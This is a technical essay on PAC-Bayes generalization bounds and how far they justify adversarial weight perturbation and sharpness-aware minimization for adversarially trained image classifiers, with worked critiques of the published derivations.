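# PAC-Bayes bounds as a justification for flattening the adversarial loss in weight space

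## Adversarial training, the robust generalization gap and PAC-Bayes bounds

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers: it fits the network to the worst nearby version of each training image instead of the image itself. The robustness it produces holds much better on the training images than on new ones. One family of methods narrows this gap by making the loss insensitive to small changes in the network's weights. The theoretical case for these methods rests on PAC-Bayes bounds, a set of theorems from statistical learning theory that limit how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

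Write $w$ for all the weights of a network, $f_w(x)$ for its output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for a loss that compares this output with the correct label $y$. The robust loss on $n$ training examples is

$$\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

The maximum inside the sum is over every input $x_i'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. For images, a common choice of $\epsilon$ lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Finding this maximum exactly is infeasible for a network of practical size, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back within the allowed distance if needed, and repeats, typically ten times. The training algorithm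 then updates the weights as usual to lower the loss on the resulting images. Because PGD can miss the worst input, a robust loss computed with it can be lower than the true one, but never higher.

The robust generalization gap is the robust error on test data minus the robust error on training data. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the network then classified 84 per cent of the training images correctly but only 43 per cent of the test images, a gap of 41 percentage points. They noted that the corresponding gap for networks trained on unaltered images stays below 10 points. Most of the 41-point gap appeared late in training. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103 and then fell while training robustness kept rising, a pattern called robust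 overfitting. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) still describes adversarial training as prone to both robust overfitting and an enlarged gap.

The remedy that Wu and colleagues proposed is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \hat L_{\text{rob}}(w+v)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

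Here $v$ is a shift of the weights, and $v_l$ and $w_l$ are the parts of $v$ and $w$ that belong to layer $l$. Each image gets its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares one $v$. In practice, AWP runs PGD on the images, takes a single step in weight space that raises the robust loss, computes the training update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. The limit $\gamma$ was 0.005 in their main experiments, or half a per cent of each layer's norm. It is relative because weights differ in size from layer to layer, and because in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change the output. They offered a PAC-Bayes bound as the reason AWP works.

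### From one classifier to a distribution over weights

If a classifier is fixed before any data is collected, its training error is the average of $n$ independent losses, each 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error on new data exceeds this average by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. This bound doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training uses the data to choose the weights. If training chooses among $M$ candidates, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows to $\ln(M/\delta)$.

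This penalty is acceptable when $M$ is small. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. If the best classifier errs on 26 per cent of the examples, its true error is below 32.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A second example has 10,000 images and a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. The formula then adds about 5.9 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1. (The paper prints 13.58, apparently by mistake, but either value makes the bound vacuous.) A bound is vacuous when it is 100 per cent error or more, because it then excludes nothing. Ordinary networks have continuous weights, so $M$ is infinite and a bound based on counting classifiers cannot be used at all.

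PAC-Bayes replaces the count with two probability distributions over weights. The prior $P$ is fixed before anyone sees the data. The posterior $Q$ may depend on the data in any way at all. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses, $Q$ need not follow from $P$ by Bayes' rule, and the training algorithm need not use $P$. The prior is a device of the analysis. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

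$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right],$$

the average, over weights drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $Q$ makes them than $P$ did. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If $P$ spreads evenly over $M$ classifiers and $Q$ settles on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, which is the old price for counting.

When the weights are continuous, the divergence is infinite if $Q$ puts all its probability on one exact setting of the weights and $P$ is, for example, a Gaussian. The theory therefore deals with a randomized predictor, which *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) defines as drawing a fresh classifier from $Q$ for every prediction. This predictor differs from the deployed network, so a bound for it applies to that network only with a further argument.

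The theorem itself is short. In the form that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, for every posterior $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

On the left, $L(w)$ is the expected loss of weights $w$ on a new example, and averaging it over $Q$ gives the test error of the randomized predictor. On the right, $\hat L(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The square root is the complexity term, which grows with the KL divergence and shrinks as $n$ grows. Because the bound holds for every posterior, we can train first and choose $Q$ afterwards.

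The proof, which Alquier sets out in full for a close relative of this bound, starts from a single fixed $w$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of $e^{\lambda(L(w)-\hat L(w))}$ over possible training sets, for any positive number $\lambda$. One then averages this over weights drawn from $P$, which is valid only because $P$ does not depend on the training set. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan converts the average under $P$ into a statement about any other distribution $Q$, with a penalty of exactly $KL(Q\,\|\,P)$. Test error then exceeds training error by at most $\lambda/8n+(KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ would turn this into a square root, but it depends on $Q$ and hence on the data, so the square-root version has a small extra logarithmic term. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced that term from $\ln(2n)$ to $\ln(2\sqrt n)$.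 For a large network this hardly matters, because the KL divergence is much larger.

### Why the robust loss needs no new theorem

This argument does not depend on what the loss measures. Maurer states his theorem for any function that assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, with the loss already built into the function. The robust 0-1 loss qualifies. For given weights, it equals 0 on an example if the network correctly classifies every input within distance $\epsilon$ of it, as *S2O* (2026) requires, and 1 otherwise. The maximum is taken separately for each example, so the losses of independent examples remain independent. The argument therefore holds with $L_{\text{rob}}$ in place of $L$ throughout and no other changes.

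Robust training error measured with PGD may be too low to use on the right-hand side of the bound. The theorem still holds if PGD defines the loss on both sides, because PGD also gives a loss of 0 or 1 for each pair of weights and example. But the theorem then bounds only the error under PGD, and a stronger attack may find more errors.

The ease of the extension is also a reason for suspicion. The attack distance $\epsilon$ does not appear in the complexity term, so for the same weights, prior and noise, the term has the same value at $\epsilon=0$ as at $\epsilon=8/255$. If the bound is to explain why the gap is 41 points in adversarial training but fewer than 10 in ordinary training, the difference has to come from larger weights or from a robust loss that rises faster when the weights move.

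### Training loss, expected sharpness and complexity

Flatness enters the picture with Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, who worked with the ordinary loss. They took as posterior the trained weights plus random noise, $w+\nu$, and then added and subtracted the training loss at $w$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)]\le\underbrace{\hat L(w)}_{\text{training loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat L(w+\nu)]-\hat L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}+\underbrace{4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(KL(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

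Expected sharpness is the average increase in training loss when noise is added to the weights, and it is small if the loss surface is flat around $w$. The factor 4 is loose, and this complexity term is about 5.7 times the one in the textbook form above. Neyshabur and colleagues were interested in trends and did not try to obtain tight bounds.

The simplest case makes both the prior and the noise Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the prior centred on zero and the posterior on $w$. Then

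$$KL(w+\nu\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

half the squared length of the weight vector, measured in units of the noise. The number of weights has dropped out, which is remarkable for networks with millions of them, but it depends on matching the two variances. Alquier gives the general formula for a posterior with its own standard deviation $s$. It has an additional part, $\frac d2\big(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\big)$, where $d$ is the number of weights. This part vanishes at $s=\sigma$. At $s=\sigma/\sqrt n$ with 50,000 training images, it comes to nearly five times $d$. Matching has a price as well, since $\sigma$ now belongs to the prior, and the prior has to be in place before the data arrive.

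Raising the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks the complexity term $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$ but raises the expected sharpness. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same tradeoff for networks that have to run with noisy weights. In this account, a flat minimum is valuable because its expected sharpness stays low at a large $\sigma$, where the complexity term is small. Flatness at a fixed $\sigma$ does not bound the complexity term unless the norm of the weights is also limited.

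Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether sharpness alone could explain generalization. They trained VGG-type convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, some with true labels and some with random labels. All of the networks reached zero training error, but memorizing random labels doesn't help a network classify new images, so a useful measure should score those networks as worse. The team computed worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in training loss over all weight changes up to a given size. It ranked the two kinds correctly for larger networks but backwards for smaller ones, where the random-label networks were in flatter regions. When the team plotted expected sharpness against KL divergence over a range of noise levels, the true-label networks did clearly better. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for instance, the random-label networks had larger norms.

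In another experiment, they mixed 10,000 correctly labelled images with a growing number of randomly labelled ones. Test error on clean images grew with the number of random labels. Worst-case sharpness tracked this increase poorly, while sharpness and norm together tracked it better. On handwritten digits, two-layer networks kept generalizing better as they got wider, but the joint measure improved only up to 128 hidden units.

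Their other objection, which needs no experiment, is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. The network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(b\,x)$ computes the same function with $a=1,\ b=1$ as with $a=10,\ b=0.1$. Weight noise of size 0.1 has a small effect on the first version but can reduce $b$ to zero in the second. Rescaling can therefore make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes. The theorem still holds, because the KL divergence does not change when prior and posterior are transformed in the same way, a point that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes in general form. The problem is the prior people use in practice, which has the same variance in every direction and does not change when the network is rescaled. As a result, the same predictions can have a good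 bound or a very bad one.

Later studies of ordinary training offer evidence both against and for pairing norm with sharpness. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, recount that a 2019 survey of more than 10,000 networks by Jiang and colleagues combined the two into one number. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap was only 0.36 using expected sharpness and 0.40 using worst-case sharpness, and removing the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues kept sharpness and complexity separate. They looked only at pairs of models in which one model was lower in both, and counted how often that model nevertheless had the larger gap. With well-chosen measures, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of cases for most of the convolutional networks they trained. For a WideResNet without batch normalization (a layer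 that standardizes the signals inside the network), it happened in about 31 per cent, and no choice of measures explained that network well. The 2017 pairing therefore holds up rather better than any single formula for combining the two quantities, including the PAC-Bayes bound.

### Sharpness as curvature

For small weight changes, both kinds of sharpness reduce to properties of one matrix. The Hessian $H$ of the training loss contains its second derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of mutually perpendicular directions in weight space. The largest, $\lambda_{\max}$, belongs to the most steeply curved direction, and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the curvatures. With $g$ for the gradient, a second-order Taylor expansion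 gives

$$\hat L(w+\nu)\approx\hat L(w)+g^\top\nu+\tfrac12\,\nu^\top H\,\nu.$$

Now average over Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient part cancels, since $\nu$ and $-\nu$ are equally likely. Products of noise on two different weights average to zero, and the square of the noise on one weight averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

$$\text{expected sharpness}\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

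For worst-case sharpness, let the weight change have length at most $r$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, the worst direction is the most curved one, and, as *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022) derives,

$$\text{worst-case sharpness}\approx\tfrac12\,r^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H).$$

This formula fails away from a minimum, where the gradient dominates and the rise is roughly $r\|g\|$, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. An adversarially trained network that still fails on 16 per cent of its attacked training images may well not be at one. The Hessian is also computed for a different loss from the one in the theorem. The theorem's 0-1 loss has no useful curvature, because it is flat except where a prediction flips, so people use the smooth loss they train on, usually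 cross-entropy.

The trace and the largest eigenvalue can rank minima differently by flatness. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 4 and 4, and another has 5 and 0. The first has the smaller largest eigenvalue, and the second has the smaller trace. In high dimensions, worst-case sharpness can also be much larger than expected sharpness. Gaussian noise on $d$ weights has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, and if $r$ is set to that length, worst-case sharpness exceeds expected sharpness by the ratio of the largest curvature to the average one. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) note in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that generalization bounds use expected sharpness, and that replacing it with worst-case sharpness gives a valid but looser bound. They studied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is almost identical to AWP but is used for ordinary training. They proved that,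 for small steps and small perturbations, SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue when it uses the whole training set at once, and the trace when it uses one example at a time. The batches used in practice are between these two sizes.

Scaling the noise to the weights fixes the rescaling problem. If weight $w_i$ receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma|w_i|$, the trace becomes $\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii}$. For the small network above, with input 1 and loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, the plain trace is 2 at $a=b=1$ and 100.01 at $a=10,\ b=0.1$, while the scaled trace is 2 at both points. AWP's limit on each layer applies the same idea more coarsely.

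However, a better-behaved measure is not necessarily a better predictor. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured scaled sharpness in modern networks, including 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and found correlations with test error close to zero or negative. This may be partly because the Hessian describes the loss only for small changes in the weights. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, the scaled Hessian trace paired with the weight norm put models in the wrong order 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The figure fell to 3.4 per cent when they measured the actual average rise in loss under noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size, which is far too large for a Taylor expansion to be reliable.

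## The bound offered as a reason for adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* covers the theory of AWP in one paragraph, section 4.3. Wu and colleagues take the bound that Neyshabur and colleagues stated for ordinary training, replace the ordinary loss with the robust 0-1 loss, and conclude that AWP controls the resulting bound, which "theoretically justifies why AWP works". The change of loss is valid, but the later steps are shakier. Some of them are easy to repair.

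### The argument as printed

Write $L_{\text{rob}}$ for the robust loss on new examples and $\nu$ for random noise on the weights. Equation 12 of the paper is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)]\le\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)]-\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n KL(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

Wu and colleagues choose Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior centred on zero, both with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and set $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ so that the noise grows with the weights. They write that the complexity term then becomes the constant $4\sqrt{\frac1n(\frac{1}{2\alpha}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta})}$, which leaves the expected sharpness to bound the robust generalization gap. To make optimization efficient, they replace the average over noise with a maximum, which can only be larger. They conclude that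 AWP controls the bound because it minimizes the robust loss at the worst nearby weights.

The formulas contain two slips. Equation 12 leaves the logarithm outside the factor $1/n$. With 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm alone would make the complexity term 15, although the error rate being bounded cannot exceed 1. The later expression puts the logarithm inside, as Neyshabur and colleagues do, where it contributes only 0.07. But that expression gets the KL divergence wrong. The divergence is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so setting $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ gives $1/(2\alpha^2)$, not $1/(2\alpha)$. The complexity term is still constant, but at $\alpha=0.005$ it is 2.5, while the printed expression gives 0.19.

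Equation 12 also limits the gap only to the expected sharpness plus the constant, so if the constant is above 1, the bound is vacuous however flat the loss is. The bound may still help to compare two networks at the same $\alpha$, since both have the same constant, but the network with the lower bound may have the larger gap, because an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that sharpness-aware methods can generalize worse than plain gradient descent even in convex problems, which are far simpler than neural networks. One of its constructions has some flat minima that generalize well and others that overfit.

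The bound still depends on the norm of the weights. Because $\sigma$ scales with $\|w\|$, larger weights mean larger noise, so the norm now affects the bound through the expected sharpness.

### A prior that follows the trained weights

The complexity term is constant only because the prior also has standard deviation $\alpha\|w\|$. The theorem does not allow such a prior, because $P$ must not depend on the training set and $\|w\|$ is known only after training. Neyshabur and colleagues had taken a similar liberty when they suggested noise of standard deviation $\alpha|w_i|+\beta$ on weight $i$, with a matching prior, but they wanted to compare networks rather than certify them.

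The standard repair is to fix a grid of candidate values for $\sigma$ in advance and make the bound hold for all of them at once. With $M$ candidates, this adds a term of $\ln M$, as choosing among $M$ classifiers does. A grid in steps of 1 per cent that spans twelve orders of magnitude has about 2,800 values. After training, one uses the grid value nearest to $\alpha\|w\|$ for both the noise and the prior. This changes the KL divergence by less than 2 per cent, and the grid adds $\ln 2800$, or about 8, which is tiny compared with 50,000 images. AWP limits each layer separately, but even one such grid for each of 20 layers adds only about 160, so breaking the rule weakens the argument very little.

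The size of $\alpha$ matters far more, and Wu and colleagues do not discuss it. AWP shifts each layer by at most $\gamma=0.005$ times its norm. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha\|w\|$ on each of $d$ weights has a typical length of $\alpha\|w\|\sqrt d$. For the noise to reach as far as AWP does, $\alpha$ has to be $\gamma/\sqrt d$, and the KL divergence is then

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}=\frac{d}{2\gamma^2},$$

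or 20,000 for every weight in the network. The "constant" doesn't depend on the norm, but it is proportional to the number of weights.

### From an average over noise to a maximum

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the maximum over $\nu$, taken literally, covers all of weight space, including networks that misclassify nearly every training image. The inequality then holds but is useless. If the maximum covers only the small region that AWP searches, the inequality needs a proof, because some draws of the noise fall outside that region. The proof is not hard in high dimensions. Almost all draws have length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains nearly all of them, and one adds to the bound the small probability that a draw falls outside it.

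Even with that repair, the maximum makes the bound looser. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, raise this objection to the theories of both AWP and SAM. They note that the derivation leads to the average loss under random noise and introduces the maximum only afterwards. If the bound explained why these methods work, training with random noise should work at least as well, but it barely helps. Later work has not closed this gap. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) proves its theorem for random noise and states that a meaningful bound for sharpness in the ascent direction is not straightforward to obtain.

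### What AWP minimizes in practice

AWP trains on cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, while the theorem uses 0-1 loss. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that image is at least $\ln 2$. Robust cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is therefore an upper bound on robust error.

Robust cross-entropy and robust error can still diverge. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust cross-entropy on test images overfitted much more severely than robust error. The cross-entropy reached about 4, whereas a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, lowered this loss without a similar reduction in error. A flatter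 cross-entropy surface may therefore leave the error surface largely unchanged.

The maximum in the theorem allows one shift of the weights for the whole training set, while AWP computes a new shift for each batch. The average of the batch maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average, so this loosens the bound again. The single ascent step has the opposite effect, because it can greatly underestimate the maximum. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for this maximization to further work. For SAM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that 100 ascent steps could give a sharpness up to ten times the one-step value.

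Approximating the maximum more closely hardly improves the trained network, however. AWP gave almost the same robustness with one, five or ten ascent steps. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) got a test error of 2.77 per cent on CIFAR-10 with both one and five steps, although the measured sharpness was about thirteen times as high with five. On CIFAR-100, five steps lowered the error only from 16.72 to 16.60 per cent. More steps at the same radius make a stronger perturbation, which might hide a benefit, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion also varied the radius. With ten steps on CIFAR-10, the best radius was half as large and the best error was about the same. If AWP and SAM worked by lowering the maximum in the bound, one would expect a closer approximation of it to help more.

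AWP may not even lower this maximum relative to the training loss. Wu and colleagues write that AWP "exactly optimizes" worst-case sharpness, but its objective is the robust loss at the shifted weights, which is the sum of training loss and sharpness. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the robust loss around an AWP-trained network, it looked flat along random directions and very sharp along adversarial ones, though they warn that such plots are hard to judge by eye.

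PGD can also understate the robust training error on the right-hand side of the bound, and Wu and colleagues' test results suggest by how much. An adversarially trained WideResNet correctly classified 56.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images under a 20-step PGD attack, but only 52.6 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. With AWP, the figures were 58.1 and 54.0 per cent. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial inputs, so the true gap may be larger.

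If PGD defines the loss on both sides of the bound, the theorem still holds, but comparisons between training methods may be wrong because PGD underestimates the adversarial loss by different amounts for different methods. In the same experiments, two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, scored 58.6 and 56.3 per cent under PGD, but 51.1 and 53.1 per cent under AutoAttack, so the stronger attack reversed their ranking. Expected sharpness is even less reliable because it is the difference between two such measurements and can be wrong in either direction.

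AWP adds an approximation of its own because, by default, it does not attack the images again after shifting the weights. Wu and colleagues criticize earlier studies of the loss surface for reusing old adversarial images, because this underestimates the robust loss at the new weights. The reuse probably does no practical harm in AWP, since the shifts are small and further rounds of attack brought little extra robustness in their experiments. But it means the loss AWP minimizes has no fixed relation to the bound, because cross-entropy and batches raise it, while PGD, the single ascent step and the reused images lower it.

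### The theorem for sharpness-aware minimization

Even a flawless version of equation 12 would limit only the error of the randomized predictor, and not that of the fixed weights $w$ that people deploy. Foret and colleagues, whose team included Neyshabur, prove a theorem for SAM that does concern the fixed weights. For a perturbation radius $r$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(w)\le\max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat L(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{r^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln n}{d}}\big)^2\Big)+4\ln\frac n\delta+8\ln(6n+3d)}{n-1}},$$

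provided that $L(w)\le\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)]$, which means that noise on the weights does not lower the test error on average.

The proof uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around $w$ and a prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_P$. By the general formula that Alquier gives, the KL divergence is smallest at $\sigma_P^2=\sigma^2+\|w\|^2/d$, where the prior is wide enough to cover both the trained weights and the noise. Its value there is $\frac d2\ln\big(1+\|w\|^2/(d\sigma^2)\big)$, which depends on the norm only through a logarithm. When the noise has the same norm as AWP's largest shift, this is about 5 per weight, compared with 20,000 per weight when the prior and noise have the same variance. Setting the variances equal removes $d$ from the formula, but makes the KL divergence much larger when the noise is small.

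The best $\sigma_P$ depends on $w$, so the proof uses a grid. Foret and colleagues fix an infinite list of variances in advance, each smaller than the one before by a factor of $e^{1/d}$, and give the $j$-th a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$. Whatever the trained weights turn out to be, some variance on the list lies within a factor $e^{1/d}$ of the best one, and using it raises the KL divergence by at most ½. The grid also adds at most $2\ln(6n+3d)$ to the logarithmic part, about 34 for 10 million weights and 50,000 images. (The proof can ignore very large weights, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1 and the theorem holds trivially.)

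The remaining step is to replace the average loss under Gaussian noise with the maximum loss in a ball. A tail bound puts the length of the noise below $\sigma(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\ln n})$ with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt n$, and the proof uses this length as the ball's radius $r$. With 10 million weights and 50,000 images, $r$ is only 0.1 per cent longer than $\sigma\sqrt d$, and the noise falls outside the ball less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The training loss is at most its maximum over the ball when the noise falls inside, and at most 1 otherwise, so the average loss under noise is at most that maximum plus $1/\sqrt n$. Foret and colleagues absorb the $1/\sqrt n$ by multiplying everything under the square root by four.

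This gives the theorem a legitimate prior and a maximum over an actual ball. The proof does not depend on what the loss measures, so the theorem also holds for the robust 0-1 loss. Setting $r=\gamma\|w\|$, which requires one more grid, makes the complexity term roughly $\sqrt{d\ln(1+1/\gamma^2)/n}$, which does not depend on the norm. Wu and colleagues' claim of a constant complexity term can thus be made sound, although at $\gamma=0.005$ the constant exceeds 1 once the number of weights reaches a tenth of the number of training images.

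SAM does not close the gaps between theorem and training. It also trains on cross-entropy, in batches, with one ascent step. Foret and colleagues also replace the square root term in their training objective with ordinary weight decay, because the term's form depends heavily on the details of the proof.

### Does noise on the weights lower the robust test error?

Extending the bound from a randomized predictor to fixed weights depends entirely on the assumption that adding noise to the weights does not lower the test error. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for the final weights, though not for every $w$. They state the assumption for noise with standard deviation $\rho$, their symbol for the radius, but the proof needs it at $\sigma$, which is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. For small noise and a smooth loss, the assumption amounts to a positive Hessian trace for the test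 loss. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* makes the same assumption and argues that even where training stops at a saddle point, most directions curve upwards. In its experiments, test accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, which supports the assumption for three networks trained with weight noise, though only on unaltered images.

The assumption is more doubtful for the robust loss. The final weights of adversarial training do worse on attacked test images than the weights from a hundred epochs earlier, so some directions in weight space must lower the robust test loss. This does not by itself break the assumption, because averaging over noise in all directions cancels the slope, and for small noise the result depends on the curvature.

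When the noise is large, the assumption is safer for the 0-1 loss in the theorem than for the robust cross-entropy used in training. A network that ignores its input gets 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, whatever an attacker does to them. The adversarially trained network in Wu and colleagues' example gets 57 per cent wrong under PGD, so noise strong enough to make it ignore its input would raise its error. If the robust cross-entropy is 4, however, noise that only makes the network less confident could lower it towards 2.3.

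Stutz and colleagues measured something close to the required quantity. They moved the weights in random directions, ran a new attack after each move, and averaged the change in robust cross-entropy on test images. The increase in loss grew as the network overfitted, which favours the assumption. But they allowed weight changes of up to half of each layer's norm, a hundred times AWP's limit.

In this average, the attacker sees each draw of the noise before choosing the image. If the attacker had to choose first, the randomness might protect the network, and noise could then lower the robust error. Training data also cannot confirm an assumption about test error. Someone with enough held-out images to check the assumption could use them to bound the network's robust error directly, without a PAC-Bayes theorem.

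### Why small batches help

The SAM theorem supports one shift for the whole training set, but in practice SAM works better when it finds a separate shift for each small group of $m$ examples. Foret and colleagues call the average worst-case sharpness over such groups $m$-sharpness. When they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of $m$, smaller groups tended to give lower test error. On two public collections of trained networks, $m$-sharpness with small $m$ also carried more information about the generalization gap than the full-data sharpness in their theorem did.

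Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed the pattern in 2022 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. SAM clearly improved generalization with groups of 128, but not with one shift for all the training data. Extending the bound to groups of 128 replaces one maximum with an average of many, which makes it looser still. They conclude that the bound ranks the only successful method last. This is slightly too strong, because one can evaluate the original bound, with its average over random noise, at whatever weights a method finds, and its value might be lowest at the weights from small-group SAM. But the derivation gives no reason to expect that, so it does not explain why small groups help.

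$m$-sharpness is also not a reliable measure of generalization by itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared networks that all had zero training error and the same weight decay. SAM with batches of 1,024 found flatter minima, measured with $m=128$, than ordinary training with batches of 128. Yet the ordinarily trained networks had lower test error (6.17% against 6.80% on CIFAR-10, and 25.06% against 28.31% on CIFAR-100). Andriushchenko and Flammarion also give the example of a linear classifier with score $y\langle w,x\rangle$, where the worst weight shift of length $r$ for a single example lowers the score by exactly $r\|x\|$, whatever $w$ is. All weights that give the training examples the same scores therefore have the same 1-sharpness, even if they score new examples differently.

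They tested two explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first was that a single ascent step comes closer to the maximum when $m$ is small, but taking more steps did not help. The second was that smaller groups change the effect of batch normalization, but the benefit remained in networks without it. They settled on a third explanation, that small groups steer training towards better solutions among the many that fit the data, and proved this for a simple class of linear networks.

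More recent work looks to the randomness of the batches. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, derive an implicit penalty on gradient variance that becomes stronger as $m$ shrinks. A short calculation shows how such a penalty can arise. Let $g_B$ be the gradient on a group $B$ of $m$ examples, and let SAM shift the weights by $\eta g_B$. To first order, the gradient at the shifted weights is that of the group's loss plus $\frac\eta2\|g_B\|^2$. Averaged over random groups, the extra part is

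$$\frac\eta2\Big(\|g\|^2+\frac Vm\Big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the full training set and $V$ is the variance of the gradients of single examples. With one shift for all the data, $V/m$ is absent.

*VASSO* (2025) disputes that variance is the cause and argues that the advantage of small $m$ may not hold universally. In its experiments, a version of SAM that computed the shift on one batch and the update on another did worse than standard SAM, although the shifts had the same variance. The calculation above suggests that this result need not contradict Luo and colleagues. The term $V/m$ appears only if the same examples determine both the shift and the update, and it averages out with two independent batches. Whichever account is right, the theorem contains no quantity that improves as $m$ gets smaller.

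A method can work well even if its penalty does not explain generalization well. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay. Penalizing $\|w\|^2$ often improves test performance, yet in many networks one can change $\|w\|^2$ greatly without changing any prediction.

### Relative perturbations and the rescaling objection

The best-known objection to sharpness rests on the same freedom to rescale weights. Stutz and colleagues scaled the weights of their adversarially trained network by factors of 2 and ½ without affecting its robustness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505 when the weights were doubled and rose to 7,936 when they were halved. Both changes are almost exactly the expected factor of four, since curvature varies with the inverse square of the scale.

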